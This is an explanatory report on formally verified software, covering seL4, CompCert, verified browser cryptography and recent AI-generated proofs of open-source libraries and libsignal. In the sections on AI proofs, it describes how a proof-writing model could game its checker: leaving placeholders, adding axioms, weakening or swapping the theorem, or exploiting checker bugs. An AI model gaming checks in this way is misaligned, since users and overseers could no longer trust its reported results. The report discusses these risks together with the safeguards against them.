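Dividing the system into parts eliminated nearly three times as many vulnerabilities as verifying the kernel. But this comparison understates the value of verification, because the division protects nothing if the kernel fails to keep the parts separate. Heiser's *seL4* points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems based on microkernels.

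### What isolation cannot prevent

A monolithic system is no more secure for running on seL4 in a single compartment. Boeing's engineers began by moving the mission computer's existing software, including Linux, into one virtual machine. Klein and colleagues note that this step adds no security by itself. An attacker who broke in through the camera would still be in the same compartment as the ground-station software.

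The benefit came when the engineers put the camera and the ground-station software in separate virtual machines and gave the network its own component. They then replaced the ground-station virtual machine with small programs that run directly on seL4. Smaller compartments give stronger isolation, but they take more work to build and spend more time exchanging messages.

Even in a well-divided system, a compromised program can misuse whatever authority it has. The helicopter's camera software is allowed to send data to the program that manages the mission, so an attacker who controls the camera software can send false data, and the receiving program has to check it. A touchscreen driver in Biggs and colleagues' study posed a more serious risk, because it needed access to a hardware connection through which an attacker could also replace the phone's startup software. That software runs before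 the kernel, so an attacker who controls it can defeat even a verified kernel.

seL4 also enforces a bad division of authority as faithfully as a good one. If a developer gives the camera software a capability for the CAN driver, the integrity theorem allows the camera software to use it. Such mistakes are easy to make, since even the quadcopter's mission computer has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities.

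Developers can reduce this risk with CAmkES, a tool that generates the detailed configuration from a description of the components and their connections. It also generates a proof that the configuration allows the same connections between components as the description. But someone still has to decide whether those connections are safe.

### Why two verified parts may not fit together

In the forum thread *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, Heiser explained why the seL4 team had not combined the proof that the kernel's C code is correct with the proof that CompCert compiles C correctly. CompCert made the kernel slower, but the bigger problem was that the two proofs use different logics and may assume different meanings for C.

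seL4's theorem is about what the C code does according to a model of C in Isabelle. CompCert's theorem is about what it does according to a definition of C in Rocq. To combine them, someone would have to show that the two accounts agree about everything the kernel does.

The definitions of C used by seL4 and CompCert differ in how they treat memory. *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018) reports that CompCert's definition is more conservative about what counts as valid C and describes pointers more abstractly. For example, seL4 converts integers to pointers, which puts it outside CompCert's theorem.

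*Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, explains why reconciling the two is difficult. The logics of Rocq and Isabelle are not directly compatible, so researchers cannot simply copy a theorem from one to the other. The seL4 tools also translate most of each C program directly into Isabelle's logic, so researchers have no general definition of C to compare with CompCert's and would have to prove agreement separately for each program.

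That would be about as much work as the team's direct check of GCC's output. The direct check and the correctness proof use the same Isabelle model of the C code, so they could be combined even if that model differed from the C standard.

Verified components on top of the kernel can have similar problems. In HACMS, the proofs about CAmkES's communication code covered only one of its three kinds of connection. Klein and colleagues expected that when security depends on several trusted components, proving that they work together would require difficult reasoning about concurrency and information flow.

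### When a verified part helps

*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) sets out what developers must prove about a system of this kind. They must show that it starts with the intended division of authority, that the trusted components do their job even if others are compromised, and that the untrusted components cannot cause the harm in question, whatever they do. Whether developers can prove all this depends largely on the system's design.

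A small verified part can protect the software around it only if everything dangerous must pass through that part. In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers gave both aircraft a geofence, a program that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. For the helicopter, they proved this program functionally correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. But a geofence is useless if an attacker can bypass it and steer the aircraft, just as the touchscreen driver's hardware connection bypassed the phone's kernel.

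The verified part's interface must also be small. Each kind of message it accepts gives an attacker something else to try and adds a case to the proof, so Klein and colleagues consider it critical to limit communication between compartments to what is necessary. They also expect the approach to become less useful as the trusted components grow in size or number.

Finally, the specification must cover the danger. A rule that the aircraft must stay inside an area does not forbid crashing there, and software that enforces the rule may fail if it receives a false position. The HACMS team deliberately left one danger out of its requirements. It assumed that an authorized operator may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, so the aircraft would also obey an attacker who had stolen the operator's identity.

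## Why do so few programs come with such proofs?

Anyone can use seL4 and its proofs for free, and some companies and governments do. Heiser's *seL4* lists national security systems, an aircraft-to-ground voice system from the company MEP, and electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024. Heiser (2026), in *OS Perspective of MCS Safety*, adds satellites and a communication device that several defense forces use. Nobody has a full count, because many products with seL4 are not public, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*. NIO reports more than 600,000 vehicles with its SkyOS software, but that figure includes cars that run other kernels.

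Verified code is still rare, and so are proofs as large as seL4's. In 2017, the main public archive of Isabelle proofs held 1.4 million lines, with an average of about 4,700 per entry. Klein and colleagues pointed out that the seL4 proofs alone came to over 600,000 lines. In a 2016 talk, Klein called verification "still far from mainstream". He had searched Google Scholar and found 1,430,000 results for "software engineering" but only 564 for "proof engineering", some of which weren't about software.

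*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel and colleagues, 2020) questioned 130 experts on formal methods, a term that covers proof and other mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Only 3% called the impact on industrial software development a success, while 64% called it a partial success and 29% a partial failure.

### What specialists blame

Garavel and colleagues also asked what holds industry back, and let each expert choose up to 12 answers. These are some of the 17 factors on offer:

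| Limiting factor | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Formal methods have a steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Many companies pay too little attention to quality and security | 56.2% |
| Standard certification processes don't properly include formal methods | 46.9% |
| Formal methods cost too much, with no immediate added value in view | 26.9% |
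| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 people who verify programs and analyzed 29 of the interviews. Nineteen interviewees said the work demands a lot of expertise, 12 mentioned the upkeep of proofs, 11 said verification needs well-defined requirements, and 10 mentioned costs and benefits. In *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, an informal survey of 31 people in American aerospace, the top barriers were education, tools and the industrial environment.

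Cost ranks only twelfth among the experts' 17 factors, which is odd because Klein summed up the remedy in his talk as "Just needs to be cheaper". But several of the more popular answers also raise the cost of a proof. Engineers with the right training are expensive if few have it, and bad tools and a steep learning curve make each proof take longer. The respondents also work on formal methods, so they may be more inclined to blame other people's education than the value of the product.

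Some obstacles would remain even if proofs were free. Users of seL4 already get its proofs for free, and uptake has still been slow. Heiser blames the amount of work left to the user, since designing a good system on such a minimal kernel takes expertise that few people have. Most successful deployments involved either seL4's creators or a company that had hired several graduates of their university, UNSW Sydney. Systems such as LionsOS now supply drivers and other missing pieces, and Heiser considers the problem largely solved, but the change is too recent for deployment figures to confirm this.

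### Cost per line, and why it misleads

In 2014, Potts and colleagues estimated that seL4's proofs cost $440 per line, including $78 for the security proofs. This was less than half the usual estimate for certified software, and they concluded that affordability was "no longer a barrier to security". If price had been the only obstacle, makers of certified software should have switched to proofs soon afterwards.

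Certification is probably one reason so few programs come with such proofs. A proof saves a company money only if the regulator accepts it in place of other evidence. Otherwise the company has to pay for both. One expert in the 2020 survey complained that regulators often look at how a company develops software instead of at the software itself. Even CompCert, which has been on sale since 2014, didn't earn credit toward certification on an aircraft until 2026.

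Most software needs no certification, so the relevant comparison for its makers is between the cost of verified code and that of ordinary code. Heiser estimated in 2016 that verified code cost two to three times as much, while Klein and colleagues wrote a year later that verification cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering.

A single cost per line also doesn't reflect the effect of size. By Heiser's square rule, a program ten times as big as seL4 would take ten times as much effort per line. In theory, splitting it into ten independent modules would cancel the increase, but Heiser calls that estimate highly optimistic. Cost is therefore a good explanation for the lack of proofs about large programs, but a weaker one for the many small, critical programs.

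### Changing code and missing specifications

A verified program needs new proof work whenever it changes. One of Klein's colleagues summed this up as "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." Eight of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed complained that proofs break for no good reason, for example when someone slightly changes a definition elsewhere. The need to maintain proofs also makes specialists harder to replace. Klein's team found that newcomers could learn Isabelle easily and microkernels without too much difficulty, but struggled to find their way around half a million lines of existing proof.

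Proofs also take work to maintain, and the amount depends on how often the program changes as well as on its size. This is partly why a stable library is a better candidate for proof than an equally small program that its owners revise every week.

Another obstacle is the lack of a specification, which would remain even if proofs took no effort. We can state exactly what a sorting function must do, but it is much harder to state what a word processor must do, or when a social network should show someone a post. One interviewee called "transcribing the user intent" the bottleneck, and another said that some requirements may be impossible to write formally. We could still prove limited claims about such programs, such as that they never read outside an array, but programmers have easier ways to get that guarantee.

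Old code combines these problems. Its programmers didn't design it for proof, and it may use language features that the verification tools don't support. Nine of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees had changed code because their tools lacked features, and eight described problems connecting verified code to unverified code, which may not supply the inputs that a proof assumes. Companies can avoid some of these problems by writing a new component, but then they have to pay for both the component and the proof.

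### Cheaper methods and weak incentives

Only 13% of the experts said that other approaches outperform formal methods. But a cheaper method can replace proofs without outperforming them if it removes enough bugs that a proof is no longer worth the extra money.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent a large group of bugs by stopping a program from reading or writing memory it shouldn't, except in sections that the programmer exempts from the checks. Heiser wrote in 2016 that a strongly typed, memory-safe language would automatically enforce many properties that his team had to prove for seL4.

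Fuzzing removes many of the remaining bugs. Regehr's later tests, for instance, found almost no miscompilation in ordinary compilers when optimization was turned off. Neither method proves that a program meets its specification, but most buyers don't ask for proof. Fifteen experts in the 2020 survey pointed out that people already trust systems built without formal methods, such as airplanes.

Buyers also find it hard to judge what a proof is worth. Potts and colleagues complained that loose use of the term "formal verification" had caused confusion and undermined confidence. Fifteen of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed had trouble explaining their work to outsiders. One said you can either ask people to trust you or lay out all the issues. A buyer who can't tell a strong guarantee from a weak one has little reason to pay more for the strong one.

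The seller often has little reason to offer a proof either, because customers bear most of the loss when software fails. One expert wrote that companies "get away with the consequences of their bad development". If this explanation is right, proofs should be more common where the developer bears the loss, and the experts' comments suggest that they are. Three of them saw virtually no gap between research and practice at hardware companies, which often can't repair a chip after selling it. Another mentioned cryptocurrencies, where any bug can cause an enormous loss. These are only a few comments, and chips also have precise specifications, so incentives may not be the whole explanation.

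### Verified code in Firefox and Chrome

Cryptography is the main exception. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two must agree on a secret key over a network that others can watch. One popular method, Curve25519, relies on arithmetic with 255-bit numbers. Most processors handle at most 64 bits at a time, so programmers split each number into pieces and carry from one piece to the next, as in long addition. If they forget a carry, the answer may be wrong for so few inputs that random tests never reveal it.

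In 2017, Mozilla replaced Firefox's 64-bit Curve25519 code with a verified version from the HACL* library. Dozens of vulnerabilities had been reported in popular cryptographic libraries the previous year, and Mozilla wanted stronger assurance. The new code was also faster. Mozilla put the gain at almost 20%, although its figures, 19,500 operations per second against 15,100, give 29%.

According to Mozilla's *Performance Improvements via Formally-Verified Cryptography in Firefox* (2020), a later verified version of Curve25519 for 32-bit processors was nearly ten times as fast as the code it replaced. One update made the 64-bit version about 27% faster, and another doubled the speed of a common encryption method on processors with suitable instructions.

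The 32-bit code came from Fiat Cryptography, a project that also supplies code to BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library. Its researchers wrote general templates for the arithmetic and proved them correct. A developer supplies the prime number for a particular curve (2^255 − 19 for Curve25519) and the processor's word size, and the system generates specialized code with its proof. One round of proof work therefore serves many curves and processors. MIT News reported in 2019 that the generated code was as fast as the best handwritten code and that about 90% of Chrome's secure communications used it. The researchers' later slides, *Fiat Cryptography*, estimate that probably over 95% of browsers' secure connections use it. BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* (2025) shows that Google's library still contained the code in July 2025.

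Despite these percentages, the verified code does only a small part of the work in each connection. Project Everest (2025), the research effort behind Firefox's verified library, set out in 2016 to replace all the software for secure web connections, including the TLS protocol. Mozilla took only the cryptographic functions at first because the project had no TLS library ready for Firefox, as the developer jcj explained in *Integrate verified cryptographic primitives into NSS*, a Mozilla bug tracker entry that was still open eight years later.

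*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the Everest library has 245,000 lines of verified source, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. Over nine years of use, the developers twice found bugs in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified support code, for instance on processors that store the bytes of a number in an unusual order.

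### What the exceptions have in common

Cryptographic functions are well suited to proof. They have clear mathematical specifications and depend on very little other code, as *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* notes. They are also small, and standards keep their required behavior fixed for years. Even so, widely used libraries were hard to verify for a long time because their code was so heavily optimized. Switching to slower code would noticeably raise a company's costs, because a cloud service uses cryptography on every packet it sends.

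So speed mattered as much as correctness. Cryspen (2025), a company that develops verified cryptography, reported that its code ran about twice as fast as a BoringSSL reference version and called this "a great argument for at-scale deployment!" Many of CompCert's customers also gained speed along with a proof.

The last condition is that users can adopt the verified code without changing much else:

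| | Verified Curve25519 | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the specification comes from** | Published mathematics | Formal definitions of C and assembly code | Written by the team for this kernel |
| **Speed compared with what users had before** | Often faster | Faster for those who had avoided optimization | Depends on how they redesign the system |
| **What users have to replace** | A few functions | The compiler | The operating system underneath their software |

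Even a small replacement has to satisfy the engineers who will maintain it. Slides from a 2018 Real World Crypto talk on the Firefox work list "readable, reviewable code" first among the requirements for getting a research project into a product. One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees had seen engineering teams reject generated code because it looked horrible.

Cloud companies use proofs for more than cryptography. Amazon's cloud division has a verified authorization engine, the software that decides whether to allow a request. Microsoft's Azure uses formal methods to check its network access rules, for example to catch a configuration that leaves a remote-login port open. Azure's check is much more limited than a proof of functional correctness, but it verifies a precise property that matters to every customer. Cloud companies run the software themselves, so they bear more of the losses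 from a failure than a company that sells software for others to run.

### CSIRO drops the seL4 group

Funders have to weigh the same costs and benefits, and they may not receive the benefits either. By 2021, the group behind seL4 belonged to Data61, the digital arm of Australia's national research agency, CSIRO. The group had shrunk from over 50 people to fewer than 20 in two years, according to its news page. In May 2021, CSIRO announced that it would no longer maintain the group, as part of a wider turn toward AI that affected up to 70 staff.

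CSIRO gave different reasons to different audiences. A spokesperson told the press that the group worked in "a mature area of technology" that was now well supported elsewhere, as iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* reported. CSIRO told unions that Data61 would leave areas that lacked critical mass, cutting-edge science or enough market demand. Its chief executive, Larry Marshall, told the Australian Senate that because seL4 was mature and open-source, it was hard to see how to build an industry or gain a national benefit from it. Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* also quotes him as saying that a company based on it was "not really feasible in Australia".

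Heiser disputed all of this in *Dishonest and Contradictory* (microkerneldude, 2021). He pointed to unfinished research, such as work on timing leaks, and to a growing number of Australian companies that relied on the group's technology. He also noted that Data61 kept its blockchain research, which had no clearer connection to AI. He thought CSIRO contradicted itself by claiming both that the technology lacked demand and that outsiders supported it well.

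Heiser was defending his own group, and the two claims conflict less than he allows, because companies around the world can benefit from open-source software while the country that paid for it earns little. Marshall's example was an earlier microkernel from the same group, which went into two billion mobile devices but was sold to Qualcomm for a one-off fee, with no continuing royalties. An agency that looks for national income will therefore undervalue a proof that everyone can use.

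UNSW gave the group six months of funding and took over most of its contracts, though one partner canceled a project worth millions of dollars. The seL4 Foundation, set up a year earlier, continued to look after the kernel, and Proofcraft now sells proofs and support. Much of the public money today comes from security and defense agencies: the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency DARPA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, Cyberagentur. The British center also builds products on seL4, according to the program for a September 2026 talk by NCSC (2026). These agencies have to defend systems against capable attackers, so they can benefit from a proof even if it never earns them money.

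### Heiser's forecast that proofs would become cheap

In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, June 2016), Heiser forecast that verified software would come to cost no more than ordinary software, and he expected to close the gap "in a few years".

His plan relied on Cogent, a programming language his colleagues had designed for systems software. Its compiler translates a program into C and generates a specification in Isabelle, with a proof that the C code meets it. People then have to prove only that the generated specification agrees with a more abstract one. Heiser estimated that this would save a third to a half of the effort.

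The group tried Cogent on a file system called BilbyFS and verified two of its operations. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Only one of the two proofs was much shorter relative to its code. It needed 9 lines of proof per line of code, while the other needed 19 (5,700 lines for 300), close to seL4's ratio of just over 20. The file systems written in Cogent also used about twice as much processor time as their C equivalents. Heiser warned against reading too much into results from such small pieces of code.

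Ten years later, the forecast has not come true for proofs that people write by hand. In his 2026 article, Heiser writes that the effort spent on seL4 "can only be justified for such a highly reusable artifact". His current project, LionsOS, uses C and Rust instead of Cogent for its new drivers. Its developers divide the system into components, most of them under 500 lines, and rely on seL4 to isolate them from one another. Early trials suggest that automated tools can verify such components one at a time, and Heiser expects the work to finish in 2027. Eight of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed looked to AI for the next reduction in cost, and one thought it could "change the cost-benefit landscape".

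## How much cheaper are proofs when AI writes them?

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the proofs' total length as about 180 million lines. The seL4 proof in 2009 was one 900th as long. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines per person-year, counting time spent on tools, so at that rate Claude's proofs would have taken about 18,000 person-years.

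Nobody would have paid for that, so AI has made some proofs practical that weren't before. But a line of Claude's proofs isn't equivalent to a line of seL4's, and the savings vary greatly between parts of the work.

### Why proofs suit language models

Language models often write things that look right but aren't. A person has to find the mistakes in ordinary code or prose, but a proof checker rejects wrong proofs automatically, so it hardly matters how many a model writes before it finds a right one. For this reason, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) calls proof writing one of the best applications of language models.

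The model usually works in a loop. It receives a goal and proposes a proof, or the next step of one. The proof assistant runs the proposal and returns a new goal or an error message, and the model tries again.

One of seL4's theorems shows how this can go wrong. It states that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling references, swapping the capabilities in two valid slots doesn't create any. The human proof has three steps. The first replaces "swap" with its definition. The second uses an existing lemma (a smaller theorem) about storing a capability and applies `wp`, a tool that works backwards from what must hold after an operation to what must hold before it. The third marks the proof as finished.

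*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, two leading models of late 2025, on this theorem. Both models misused `wp` and cited lemmas that don't exist, and they still failed to prove it after several rounds of Isabelle's error messages.

The team's own system uses a much smaller model, trained on other seL4 proofs, with a more elaborate loop:

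1. The model proposes 128 possible next steps for the current goal.
2. Isabelle tries each one. If a step cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real lemmas with similar names. If the step fails because it uses the wrong proof command, the system tries the same lemmas with other common commands.
3. Other tools search for counterexamples to the new goals. A goal with a counterexample is false, so the system discards it, along with any duplicates.
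4. The system continues from the goals with the best scores. If it gets stuck, it passes the top 16 to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that calls automatic solvers.

For a theorem about adding signed integers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% of them led to duplicate goals, and just over half of the rest led to goals with counterexamples, so about a quarter were worth exploring.

The checker protects users only if the model can't get around it. A model could leave a "sorry" (a placeholder for a missing step) in the proof, add a convenient axiom, or replace the theorem with an easier one. It might also find a bug in the checker. An honest developer is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a program that tries thousands of variations until the checker accepts one is more likely to. Users can guard against all this by fixing the theorem in advance, rejecting placeholders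 and new axioms, and running the finished proof through a second checker.

### Tests on seL4's own proofs

He and colleagues tested their system on about 2,800 theorems from seL4, without showing it the human proofs. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 660 theorems, which were all the theorems from one file in each of the project's ten categories of proof. Both teams used models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small enough for a company to run on its own machines.

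| | He and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **How the model works** | Searches one step at a time | Writes a whole proof, with up to 256 attempts |
| **Theorems proved** | 2,167 (78%) | 341 (52%) |
| **Comparison** | Sledgehammer alone: 40% | GPT-4 in an earlier study, on different theorems: 27% |

These success rates overstate how much work the models could save, because most of the successes were on short proofs. For the theorems that He and colleagues' system proved, the human proofs averaged under three lines. Those proofs made up 36% of the lines of proof in the test, compared with 15% for the theorems that Sledgehammer proved on its own. When the human proof was longer than 10 lines, the system succeeded about 20% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' successful proofs averaged two steps.

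Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof. On a sample of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. This help is not available for new theorems, which have no human proof yet.

He and his colleagues estimate that their system would save experts 71% of the effort of writing proofs. To get this figure, they gave the system the beginning of each human proof and measured how much of the proof it needed before it could finish the rest. But a person working on a new proof can't be sure that the first steps are right until the proof is complete, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

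Both tests also started from theorems that people had already stated. To reach that point, seL4's developers had to find the kernel's invariants and divide one proof into thousands of smaller ones. Invariants took about 80% of the effort in the proof that connects seL4's two specifications, and neither test required a model to find any.

He and colleagues' system found 58% of its proofs in less than 10 minutes each. About 94% of the proofs that Zhang and colleagues' model generated differed from the published human versions, so the model was not simply copying them.

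Larger models can do more of the project. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a formalization in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed many complex steps by itself but still needed an expert as "project manager". The projects in late 2026 gave agents much more independence.

### Fuzzing tests turned into theorems

Claude's 180 million lines came from a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the results. The researchers used existing tests instead of writing a specification for each library.

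The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each library has one or more entry points, small test programs that accept any sequence of bytes and pass it to the library. For example, an entry point for an image library might treat the bytes as an image file and try to open it. The fuzzer reports any input that makes the entry point crash.

Replacing "the inputs that the fuzzer tried" with "every input" turns such a test into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the resulting property is that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check for a condition that should always hold). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so even years of fuzzing can cover only a negligible fraction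 of them.

Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries. The proofs cover RISC-V machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they do rely on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the typical size of a proof as about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a program of 18,000 instructions.

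A proof cannot succeed if the program has a bug that violates the theorem, as the faulty binary search showed. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

This is better evidence for proof than the bug counts from seL4's development, because these libraries had been through OSS-Fuzz, while seL4 had received little testing at that point. But it doesn't separate the value of the proofs from the value of having Claude study the code. Language models can also find bugs without proving anything. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find bugs that automated tools usually miss, and found that the simplest methods worked best.

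That later study was about logic bugs, in which a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. Such bugs rarely cause a crash, so most would not violate Claude's theorems. A library that rejected every input as invalid would satisfy the no-crash theorem, just as a search function that always returns 0 satisfies a theorem about memory safety.

The project also produced stronger results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter meets a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of them, and OpenNET reports that the remaining 850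 or so were known edge cases.

The no-crash theorems apply only to RISC-V programs, while most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. A memory bug in the C source would usually affect all three versions, so the proofs are good evidence about the x86 and Arm versions. But their machine code is different, and no theorem covers it. The theorems also don't cover programs with several threads, libraries loaded while a program is running, or faulty hardware.

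### Signal and ordinary Linux programs

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about Arm machine code that people use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. They proved much more than the absence of crashes. One theorem is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after such a theft.

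Cryptographers had already proved properties like these about descriptions of protocols. AlphaProof Code produced the first proofs that connect such properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

In the system, one agent writes the specification in Lean with guidance from people. Other agents then write the proofs by themselves, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's core confirms that it establishes the approved specification. This prevents an agent from making its job easier by changing the theorem.

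The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines contain the specifications and a description of how Arm processors execute instructions. People need to read only these lines, about one for every 250 lines of proof. But 26,000 lines is still three times the length of the original seL4 kernel, and a mistake in any of them could weaken the result. People can reuse the processor description for other programs.

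Another project worked on verifying ordinary Linux programs on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a program's execution from when Linux starts it until it exits. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, which runs a lot of its own code before the programmer's code begins.

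glibc is hard to verify because its authors optimized it heavily. For example, C programs compare two pieces of text with a function called `strcmp`. In musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, the RISC-V version has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The glibc version for the processor in the x86 project has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Before it reaches the programmer's code, a simple C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V.

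Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026, using leading AI models with guidance from human experts. By 30 October, when they published their first result, they had a model of x86, a set of reusable proof tools and a security proof about a complete program. But the theorem has many conditions. It assumes that the program runs on the exact processor in the team's test machine, that it uses a single thread, and that requests to the Linux kernel for memory never fail. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, although it restricts what the program may do before then.

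### Why line counts mislead

The original seL4 proof has about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. In the Anthropic project, the proof for one entry point of cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format, has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C. That is about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, or 70 times seL4's ratio, for a weaker theorem.

Much of the gap arises because the two ratios count different things. The seL4 proof is about C, while the cJSON proof is about machine code, and a single line of C may become many instructions. A compiled program can also include code from the C library, which the 391 lines leave out. OpenNET's typical figures are 600,000 lines of proof for 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, which isn't far from seL4's 23 per line of C.

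People also have reason to keep proofs short, because they must write and later repair them. An agent can repeat nearly the same argument a thousand times with little effort. Even the total number of lines depends on how they are counted. Smith gives 180 million for the project, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, attributes a billion to Claude.

Line counts were a poor measure of effort even when people wrote every proof. Under Heiser's rule, effort grows with the square of a specification's size, so no fixed ratio of effort to size can hold for both small and large programs. In seL4, the proof effort for a change depended more on the invariants it affected than on the amount of code.

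A better measure would be the hours people spend plus the cost of running the models. category.xyz, a blockchain developer's site, gives one rough comparison. In July 2025, the developers spent 4 person-weeks on a Rocq proof that any transaction their system accepts can pay its fees. They now expect agents could do more than 95% of such a proof automatically. That would cut the human work from four weeks to about a day, but this is a guess, because they haven't repeated the proof.

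### Are specifications the new bottleneck?

In September 2026, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic reported using Claude to describe one of the company's software tools in Lean. This took a couple of short prompts and led to 16 sets of fixes. Some readers concluded that anyone could now verify a program just by asking, while others replied that nobody knew what such proofs were about.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, partly agree with the skeptics. They accept that the bugs in Anthropic's tool were real, but object that when a model writes the description of the program, the specification and the proof, the checker examines only the proof. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in experts still being needed, but they give concrete examples.

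The description may not match the program. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps its copies consistent. Etcd uses a well-known method called Raft, and Claude essentially repeated the description in the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

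The specification may also fail to express what its author meant. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test in which models had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, since 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. One model made x a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true and can be proved. In another study, an agent produced Lean statements that compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

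An agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to make such mistakes. When seL4's developers couldn't prove something, they had to decide whether the code or the specification was wrong, and they fixed bugs in both. An agent might instead weaken the specification to finish the proof.

The projects at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Zellic avoid the first problem because they prove theorems about the machine code itself. They need only a description of the processor, which researchers can test thoroughly and reuse for every program.

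In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate CPython functions into Lean line by line. They compare each translation with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tries to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviews the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Testing can't show that a translation is exact, but it would probably have exposed a description that differed from the code as much as Etcd's did.

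Kleppmann accepts that the main difficulty will move to the specification, but argues that writing one is much easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. seL4's records support him. Klein and colleagues put the writing of the specifications at half a person-year, out of 20.5 for the whole correctness proof. Even if we add the 2 person-years for the Haskell prototype, from which a tool generated one of the specifications, the proofs and their tools still took most of the effort. Tolmach and Klaus, by contrast, write that the kernel took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. The half person-year of writing did not produce a finished specification, since the proof work led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification.

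A June 2026 forecast by Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, extends the optimistic case to compilers, Linux and chips. Compilers and chips are easier because programming languages and instruction sets can be defined precisely, and CompCert's developers have already written some of those definitions. Linux is far harder because it is so large and no formal document describes everything it should do. Claude's 239 proofs are little evidence about verifying Linux, because each covers a separate, modestly sized program, while the parts of a kernel depend on one another.

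The critics have the stronger case about most other software, because cheaper proofs don't help a company that can't state what its word processor or social network should do. Cheaper proofs don't provide a specification for AI alignment either.

### Which of seL4's costs have fallen?

The cost of proofs about machine code has probably fallen by the largest factor. The seL4 team spent 2 person-years checking GCC's output for a single kernel, and the check only partly succeeded at the usual optimization setting. AI agents now prove theorems directly about optimized machine code, including handwritten code. But recompiling a program may change its machine code, and agents may then have to repair the proof.

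Tools and libraries took 9 person-years, more than any other part of seL4. Zellic and V12 built theirs in six weeks, though they started with a mature proof assistant. Klein and colleagues forecast that proving a similar new kernel correct with existing tools would take 6 person-years. That is a fairer baseline for measuring AI's contribution than the 20.5 person-years the original proof took.

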